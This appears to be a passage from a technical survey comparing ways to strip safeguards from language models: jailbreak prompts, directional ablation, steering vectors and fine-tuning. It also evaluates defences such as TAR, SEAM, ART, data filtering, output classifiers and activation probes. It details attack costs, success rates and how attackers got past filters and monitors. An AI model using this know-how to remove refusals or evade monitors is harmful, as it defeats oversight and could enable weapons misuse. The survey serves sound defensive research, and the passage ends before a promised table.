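A developer can test only the jailbreak prompts it knows about, and attackers may later find better ones. Che and colleagues asked whether tampering with a model could reveal its vulnerability to those prompts in advance. If so, tampering would be a useful test even for a closed model whose customers cannot access its activations.

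For 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology texts recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning therefore gave an estimate of what prompts could achieve that, if wrong, was likely to be too high. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack for 60 of the 65 models.

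Adding tampering results also improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt would work. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between its predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results did not improve predictions of how well prompts would work on average, and they were little help in predicting how the models would do on a different biology test from the Institute.

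The evidence is weaker for refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the attacks on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight, but it generally did no better than Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that spreads a jailbreak over several conversation turns. A model that withstands brief fine-tuning could still fail against an attack like Cascade.

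### Nine kinds of tampering on 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of nine tampering attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model. Two of these used harmless text, to imitate a well-meaning developer, and six used harmful examples. The ninth, the embedding attack, left the weights unchanged and optimised a few artificial token vectors that the model processed along with the request.

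Fine-tuning results depend heavily on the training settings, so Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations for each model and fine-tuning attack. They kept the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score, excluding any that reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test, by more than a tenth. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the selected version of Qwen3 8B had fallen from 59% to 18% accuracy. It complied with harmful requests but would probably have been little use to an attacker.

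Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The table gives the average score over all models for the six attacks that used harmful examples.

| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in another language | 0.76 |
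| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. The attacker adds the same jailbreak text to every training example, and the model learns to comply with requests that contain it. The competing-objectives version, which sets the model's training to be helpful against its safety training, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but it was only slightly stronger than ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was almost as effective as training all the weights.

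Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. In a smaller experiment with LoRA fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81. Some very small models appeared more resistant, mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This may be partly because its settings were not tuned, since each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run.

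### Why activation attacks look strong in some studies and weak in others

Arditi and colleagues found that changing activations through directional ablation could match the best jailbreak prompts, while the only activation attack in TamperBench, an embedding attack, was among the weaker ones. These findings are compatible because the two attacks work differently. Directional ablation removes a component that the model uses to refuse, at every layer and for every token. The embedding attack leaves that component in place and adds artificial tokens at the input, so it is in effect a jailbreak prompt made of arbitrary vectors instead of words. Neither TamperBench nor Che and colleagues tested directional ablation, so their results provide little evidence about how it compares with fine-tuning.

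| Study | Directional ablation | Vector found by gradient descent | Fine-tuning | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, HarmBench comparison | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Che and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hossain and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The safeguards differed as well. Ablation adds no information, so it may do little to recover a subject that a model has unlearned, whereas fine-tuning does this well. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that abliteration still works on some models hardened against fine-tuning.

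Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare because they depend on how the answers are judged. Hossain and colleagues scored the same answers with two versions of the StrongREJECT evaluator, and the average score for Llama 3 8B under malicious attacks was 0.85 with one and 0.76 with the other. Niloy and Rahaman measured a success rate of 41% for Llama 3.1 8B when they searched for refusal phrases, but 18% when they used a judge model. Their phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so the search counted dozens of refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

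No study has yet compared directional ablation, well-tuned fine-tuning and strong jailbreak prompts on the same current model, with the same requests and judge, an equal budget for each attack and a common limit on lost ability. Such a comparison would need to include both models that refuse and models that have unlearned the material. Checking written answers as well as exam scores would also help, since Dombrowski and colleagues found damage that multiple-choice tests missed. TamperBench's 10% limit is based on a multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores for writing, mathematics and coding usually fell too, but models that stayed within the limit may still have lost quality.

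### Persistence, detection and repair

A jailbreak prompt affects only the conversation that contains it. A change to activations lasts only while the software keeps applying it, so an intruder who loses access to a server also loses the effect. Abliteration and fine-tuning permanently change the model's weights, so anyone who receives the altered file gets a model that no longer refuses.

Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. When Kabir and Tiganj restored the original refusal direction in the activations, abliterated models largely went back to refusing. Models altered by reinforcement learning recovered only partly, and those altered by supervised fine-tuning hardly at all. This could help a company repair an altered model it has received, but the company would need the original model to obtain the direction.

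Providers have the most control over jailbreak prompts, because the text passes through their servers. They can filter it, block accounts and train the next model on attacks they have seen. A reminder in the system prompt can also help. In a small test by Niloy and Rahaman, a reminder lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving it at 10% or less. They used 20 prompts per model and scored the responses by refusal phrases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A reminder offers no protection against people who run the model themselves, because they can delete the reminder, as the Llama 2 results show.

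A host can inspect fine-tuning jobs and test the resulting models, although data that looks harmless can still do damage. Changes to activations on a server are harder to notice because the prompt and the stored weights both look normal. The operator therefore has to monitor the inference engine. Once the weights are public, the only safeguards left are those in the weights, and ablation and fine-tuning can both alter them.

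### The methods side by side

The table lists directional ablation and vectors found by gradient descent separately because they differ in the resources they require and in their effects. StrongREJECT scores measure the quality of harmful answers as well as compliance, so they are not directly comparable with success rates.

| | Jailbreak prompts | Directional ablation and abliteration | Vectors found by gradient descent | Fine-tuning |
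|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text input; GCG also needs the weights of the target or a similar model | Read and write access to activations, or the weights | Write access and gradients | The weights, or a hosted service |
| Computing cost | None for a handwritten prompt; up to about 25,700 forward passes for GCG | Under $5 for a 70B model | About 1,800 forward passes | As little as one training step; much more with a search for good settings |
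| Success against refusals | 29% at least partly harmful for simple prompts on recent open models; up to 84% for GCG on older ones | 78–84% on older Qwen models; 4–23% on Llama 2 with its system prompt and 61–80% without; mixed on newer models | Comparatively mild on 7–8B models | Average StrongREJECT scores of 0.76 to 0.84 with harmful examples |
| Recovery of unlearned knowledge | Usually small | Not tested in these studies | Tends to succeed where prompts do | Usually large |
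| Damage to general ability | None to the model, but answers can get worse | Usually small | None to the weights | From slight to severe, depending on the training |
| Persistence | One conversation | While the software applies it; permanent if stored in the weights | While the software applies it | Permanent in that copy |
| Can a provider detect it? | Often, on its own servers | Only by monitoring the engine, or by checking the weights for abliteration; not on private copies | Only by monitoring the engine; not on private copies | Often, in a hosted service; not on private copies |
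| Can a provider patch it? | Yes for a closed model, though new prompts may work | On its own servers, by removing the intruder or reloading the weights; not in copies already downloaded | On its own servers, by closing off the access; not in copies already downloaded | In a hosted service, by blocking the tuned model; not in copies already downloaded |

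## Training models to resist tampering

Ablation or a little fine-tuning removes an open model's ordinary safeguards, so researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive tampering. Most of their methods try to stop attackers from using harmful knowledge that the model still has. These methods have often failed when outsiders tested them or when the attacker switched to a different attack. A few methods keep the knowledge out of the model instead. This approach has held up better, but it suits only some kinds of harm, and an attacker can still supply the missing information.

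Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A defence can only make tampering harder, so the useful questions are how much harder, and for which attacks.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer attacks the model over and over during training. The developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy on hazardous data for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The full objective is

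$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ measures how unsafe the attacked copy is. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ protects ordinary ability by penalising bad predictions on harmless text and any shift in the residual stream on that text. The two $\lambda$s set the balance. Working out exactly how the starting weights affect the end of a 64-step attack would cost too much, so Tamirisa and colleagues take the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones.

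The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions over many tokens when it reads hazardous text worked better than maximizing the attacker's training loss. When the model was trained to maximize that loss, the loss spiked in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. Training for spread-out predictions eventually held the simulated attacker back at every step.

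Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about three hazardous subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. They averaged the results over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which differed from those used in training. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. All figures are percentages.

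| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Attacks removed nearly all of RMU's protection but left most of TAR's intact. However, TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That figure may understate the damage, since Che and colleagues found that their TAR model could barely write.

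TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some learning rates (the size of each training step) that the rehearsals had not covered. They expected later work to fix this easily.

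### Making harmful training backfire

If an attack on a TAR model fails, the attacker still has a working model and can try again. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that aims to leave the attacker without a working model. It trains the model so that learning from harmful examples ruins its general ability.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. One step of harmful fine-tuning, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$. To a first approximation, the loss on harmless text then changes by

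$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} \approx -\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the attacker's training also helps with harmless tasks, or at least does no damage. If they point in opposite directions, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore includes the cosine similarity of the two gradients in its objective and drives it down:

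$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps and the damage has more time to build up. The second term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep it stable. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

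In Llama 2 7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. To see whether protection extended to new topics, Wang and colleagues trained the model on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from seven others. Under the gentlest attack, the defended model's harmfulness score was 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model. Under the most aggressive attack, the defended model scored zero and the undefended model 77.5%, but the defended model's average on the general tests fell to 26.6%, which is close to guessing on some of them.

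If the model collapses during an attack, the attacker can start again from the downloaded file. The defence therefore protects the model only if no attack setting yields harmful answers while leaving the model useful. Wang and colleagues found no such setting among the attacks they tried, including one that also trained the model on harmless tasks. They leave tests on very large models and attacks tailored more closely to the defence to future work.

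### Training on disturbed activations

Circuit breakers act on the activations that lead to a harmful answer, whether or not the model would have refused. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the objective as having two parts. On harmless text, activations $h$ should stay where they were in the original model, $h_0$. On harmful text, they should turn until they are at right angles to the original ones. In simplified form, the developer minimises

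$$\big\lVert h(x_{\text{harmless}}) - h_0(x_{\text{harmless}})\big\rVert + \max\!\big(0,\; \cos\big(h(x_{\text{harmful}}),\, h_0(x_{\text{harmful}})\big)\big)$$

Later layers then receive vectors they cannot use, and the harmful answer becomes incoherent. Che and colleagues tested this method under the name representation rerouting and found that it resisted prompt attacks well but tampering poorly. Tamirisa and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time against a model with circuit breakers, more often than against the ordinary model. O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly removed the protection.

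Latent adversarial training prepares a model for tampering with activations. At each step, a search looks for the disturbance $\delta$, within some limit on its size, that does most to bring out unwanted behaviour. The developer then trains the model to behave well despite it:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, h + \delta)$$

ReFAT replaces this search with a known attack. It ablates the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. DeepRefusal is similar, but ablates the direction at randomly chosen layers and points in the answer. This also trains the model to return to a refusal after it has started to comply.

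A model trained against one ablated direction may simply move its refusals to another. The fail-closed training of Coalson and Hong deals with this by keeping every earlier direction ablated while the model learns the next. In round $k$, the developer minimises the loss on refusals with the directions $\hat{r}_1, \dots, \hat{r}_k$ all removed:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}\big(\theta;\; \hat{r}_1, \dots, \hat{r}_k \text{ ablated}\big)$$

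Spreading refusal across a model's activations makes it harder to remove, but still possible to remove at least in part, because a new search still found a direction whose removal stopped some refusals.

### Claimed and measured resistance

Developers of defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed attacks by other researchers and concluded that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and that standard methods can fail within dozens. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

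These figures are in different units. One training step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps with 16 examples each would cover 4,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues, citing the review, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the evidence shows. Their suite of tampering attacks, TamperBench, provides many direct retests, which are more informative.

They first tested five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, published by the inventors of the defenses. The defenses were TAR, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT and CRL, a variant of circuit breakers. Only CRL and TAR showed any improvement. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but under malicious attacks both models averaged 0.85. TAR reduced the worst score under any attack by 0.12, from 0.88.

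TAR's improvement came with a large loss of ability. Before any attack, the released TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of the drop came from incorrectly formatted answers, and the rest from wrong answers. A model that has lost this much ability may give poor answers to harmful requests because it is less capable in general, and few people would choose to use it.

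Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.1, yet attacks still brought the average StrongREJECT score to at least 0.70. With four others, the average StrongREJECT score after attack stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

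The seven defences did not include SEAM, but they did include SDD, which also aims to make harmful fine-tuning spoil the model's answers. SDD was one of the four that made almost no difference. TamperBench is a hard test for such a defence because it tries many training settings and rejects any that reduce the model's general ability too much, as a patient attacker would.

Some defences did work against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, then tuned each defence's settings against it. Booster, which trains a model to be less sensitive to harmful updates, lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. A hosted fine-tuning service can impose similar limits on training steps and harmful data, so such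 defences may be more useful there than in an open model.

### Abliterating the defended models

TAR and SEAM are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked the defended models with abliteration instead. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three public sets of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after abliteration.

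| Test set | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave very little protection, while TAR appears to have given a good deal. The reported success rates are high partly because Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently abliterated versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. An attacker who used a single version, chosen in advance by testing on other requests, would have succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM and 6% against TAR. With ten versions chosen this way, the attacker would have reached, on average, about 85% of the success rate for all 96.

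The figures for TAR are also inconsistent. One table gives 33% on HarmBench and another gives 77% for what should be the same measurement, and the two figures for AdvBench are 62% and 68%. In a later experiment with a different judge model, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests against TAR and 99% against the undefended model. TAR probably makes abliteration somewhat harder, but how much harder is unclear from these numbers. As in the other studies, TAR also made the model less capable. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for the model with SEAM.

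Kuo and colleagues propose a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, they abliterate a copy of the model at whichever layer makes harmful answers most likely. They then update the original weights to make those answers less likely in the copy. With $\tilde\theta$ for the abliterated weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -\log \mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta;\, \text{harmful answers}) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\, \text{safe replies})$$

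On a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced the rate from 76% to 55%. With ART alone, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

### Resistance to one attack and not another

Kuo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of tampering on Llama 3.1 8B, using the second judge model. The fine-tuning attack used data that was 10% harmful.

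| Defence | Success after fine-tuning | Success after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART reduced the success rate of abliteration by 34 percentage points but gave no protection against fine-tuning. A defence targets the attacks its designers anticipated, and an attacker who has the weights can choose a different one. SEAM, for example, makes a model self-destruct when fine-tuning follows the gradient, but abliteration does not use gradients. In a separate test, abliterating the SEAM model lowered its MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the model did not self-destruct.

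TAR has a similar limit. It makes harmful behaviour hard to restore through the kinds of fine-tuning simulated during training, but this protection may not extend to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Conversely, a model trained with a defence like ReFAT may learn to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed, but further training can still teach it to stop refusing.

Combining TAR with ART gave the lowest attack success rate for fine-tuning and nearly the lowest for abliteration. Developers could also train models to resist pruning, merging and other forms of tampering, though Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested tamper-resistant models thoroughly against most of these. Each addition takes computing time and may make the model less capable. As long as the model still has the knowledge, an attacker could recover it with a single method that the developer didn't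 train against.

### Leaving knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some of them without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and did not measurably reduce the models' general ability.

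The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the missing knowledge back either. An attack that added optimised vectors to the models' activations did better than expected, raising scores on multiple-choice questions. It failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, so it may have taught them to guess well instead of recovering any knowledge of biology.

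Ten thousand steps is still a short attack. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be the greater obstacle. The collection they used was designed to be fairly harmless, and making it, its test questions and similar material on other subjects cost over \$200,000. Dangerous documents would probably be harder to get, but nobody has measured how much harder or how many an attacker would need.

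They also added documents with deliberate errors to the training data, to replace the missing knowledge with false information. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the removed documents to a different use. A filtered model can still learn about a subject from passing mentions in the text that remains. At regular intervals during training, they therefore take a step in the wrong direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them:

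$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\, \text{kept text}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\, \text{removed text})$$

Here $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens. In token filtering, the developer hides individual medical words and phrases, either in addition to whole documents or instead of them.

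| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, and DETER caused little loss of ability outside medicine and biology. The advantage grew with model size, but the largest model had a billion parameters, which is still tiny, and the trend may not continue. The barrier is low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is roughly the length of twenty novels and about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

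Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study. The different tests probably explain much of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical papers, which can improve as a model picks up the papers' vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi also used medical exam questions. At the end of a longer attack, the DETER models still scored lower on these than the document-filtered models, but they were no better protected than the models with token filtering. Developers should therefore be careful about citing either token count as a measure of a filtered model's resistance to tampering.

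### Removing knowledge or guarding it

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has a basic advantage over guarding access to that knowledge, because ablation cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore counts filtering training data among the most durable defences for open models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

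An attacker can get around the filtering of hazardous text from training data by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract first. Adding circuit breakers stopped this, because the model could no longer use hazardous text in its prompt. But after the researchers fine-tuned the models, no defence or combination of defences withstood the same test. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help to read it. A capable model might still help by finding and combining many papers, which their test did not measure.

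Filtering training data also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can leave out. Developers therefore have little choice but to guard access to a model's internals if they want to prevent its use for harassment or fraud.

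Filtering also has practical drawbacks. Developers have to decide what to filter before training begins and may discover a mistake only at the end of a very expensive run, whereas they can add a safeguard like TAR or ART to a finished model. Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, though a company with a closed model could give it back to approved customers through a private database. Results have varied too. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open gpt-oss model, and they note that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why results differ.

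Computer security may be the hardest case for filtering training data, because the knowledge needed to find and exploit a flaw is largely the knowledge needed to fix it, and much of it is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can work here as an open question. Developers may have to rely on guarding this knowledge within the model instead. A failed safeguard would matter soonest in this area, because it is where open models have recently become most useful to attackers.

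## Controlling who can reach activations

Training has not yet produced a capable open model that reliably withstands tampering, so developers also control who can reach the activations. These controls are built into the server's software or hardware, and how much they help depends on who runs the server. The table shows how six of them fare against each of the four attackers.

| Control | Customer | Operator | Third party | Holder of the weights |
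|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning text only | Blocks direct access to activations | No effect | Helps until they break into the server | No effect |
| Filtered menu of features | Limits the choice of vectors, but innocent ones can still weaken refusals | No effect | No effect inside the server | No effect |
| Limit on steering strength | Prevents the most extreme changes | No effect | No effect inside the server | No effect |
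| Separate input and output filters | Catch many harmful answers | Can switch them off | Work only on text that passes through them | Can leave them out |
| Vetting and logging | Deter misuse and help trace it | Help if somebody else keeps the logs | May reveal an intrusion afterwards | No effect |
| Trusted hardware with attestation | No effect on what the interface allows | Makes it hard to read or change memory without a physical attack | Same as for the operator | No effect |

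### Restricting the interface

A text-only interface is a simple way to deny customers both read and write access to activations, but it also restricts honest customers. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company using a closed model as an agent cannot check its activations for warning signs and has to trust the provider to do so. The essay's author and colleagues instead train classifiers on the activations of open models to predict, just before an agent uses a tool, whether the tool is necessary and how risky the action is.

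A provider that sells steering can restrict which vectors customers use. The best-documented case is Ember. *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three measures that Goodfire took before releasing Ember. The company removed features associated with harmful content, explicit material or malicious behaviour. It filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. It also let safety researchers request access to the removed features by email, and assessed each request.

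The first measure fails because features with innocent labels, such as "brand identity", can weaken refusals. Goodfire could have tested each feature's effect instead of relying on what it was associated with, but the number of tests grows quickly. Testing 1,000 features on 100 harmful requests at a single steering strength requires 100,000 answers. Customers can also combine features, and testing all 499,500 pairs would require about 50 million answers.

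Vetting only the people who request the removed features has a related weakness. An attacker who can get past the model's refusals by steering with the public features has no reason to apply for the others. Vetting would be more effective if it covered everyone who steers the model.

Input and output filtering is the most robust control in principle, because an output filter checks the text itself, regardless of which feature produced it. But Ember's filtering did not stop its public interface from returning the scam email that Korznikov and colleagues requested.

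Limiting the strength of steering would not have prevented this, since they used the service's default. A limit also treats all directions alike. Adding a vector $v$ changes the component of the activations along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ by

$$\lVert v \rVert \cos(v, \hat{r})$$

With a limit of 10 on the vector's length, a vector of that length pointing directly against the refusal direction changes the activation's component along that direction by 10. A vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.027, the average for the most damaging features in *The Rogue Scalpel*, changes it by 0.27. A limit low enough to make the first vector harmless would probably leave ordinary features with no useful effect. A moderate limit still keeps activations closer to their normal range, which should prevent some accidental failures and much nonsensical output.

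### Filters outside the model

A separate filter can catch a harmful answer whether the user got it with a jailbreak prompt, a steering vector or fine-tuning. Steered answers may even be easier to catch, because a steered model can answer in plain language. Users who rely on prompts often have to make the model write in code or metaphor to get past a filter, and this makes the answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such disguise and to 32.3% with another. An attacker could still combine steering with a disguise.

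Anthropic's earlier system used one filter for the request and another for the answer. Attackers got past the first by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text, and past the second by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a filter that checks the answer together with the request while the model is still generating the answer. They then reduced the compute required by adding a lighter check that selects which conversations go to the main filter.

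Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on most of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Costs are relative to the first system.

| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
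| Separate filters for request and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A check on activations, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is better established than the gain in security. The last system had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. If it had the same breach rate as the first system, we would expect 3.7 breaches, but would still see one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the last system. Experts working outside the paid programme found jailbreaks that worked on most questions against the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

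### Monitors that read activations

The cheap check in the last system is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's own activations. For a token with activations $h$, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training has set the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer and averaged the scores over recent tokens, so that one odd token would not stop an answer. When the score passes a threshold, a separate filter reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores before taking the sigmoid:

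$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{filter}}$$

The system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month but was not allowed to block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the filter.

A probe takes little compute because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, a probe takes about $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Probes and filters also tend to make different mistakes, so using both caught more jailbreaks than using either alone.

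Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe can fail badly on text unlike its training data, particularly long prompts. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 200-token harmful request, and the probe gives each token in the request a score of 5 and every other token −1. The average score is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead would catch the request, but in a real prompt that long, some harmless token is likely to score highly too.

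The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt as text. All three probes were trained only on short prompts. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote as stories.

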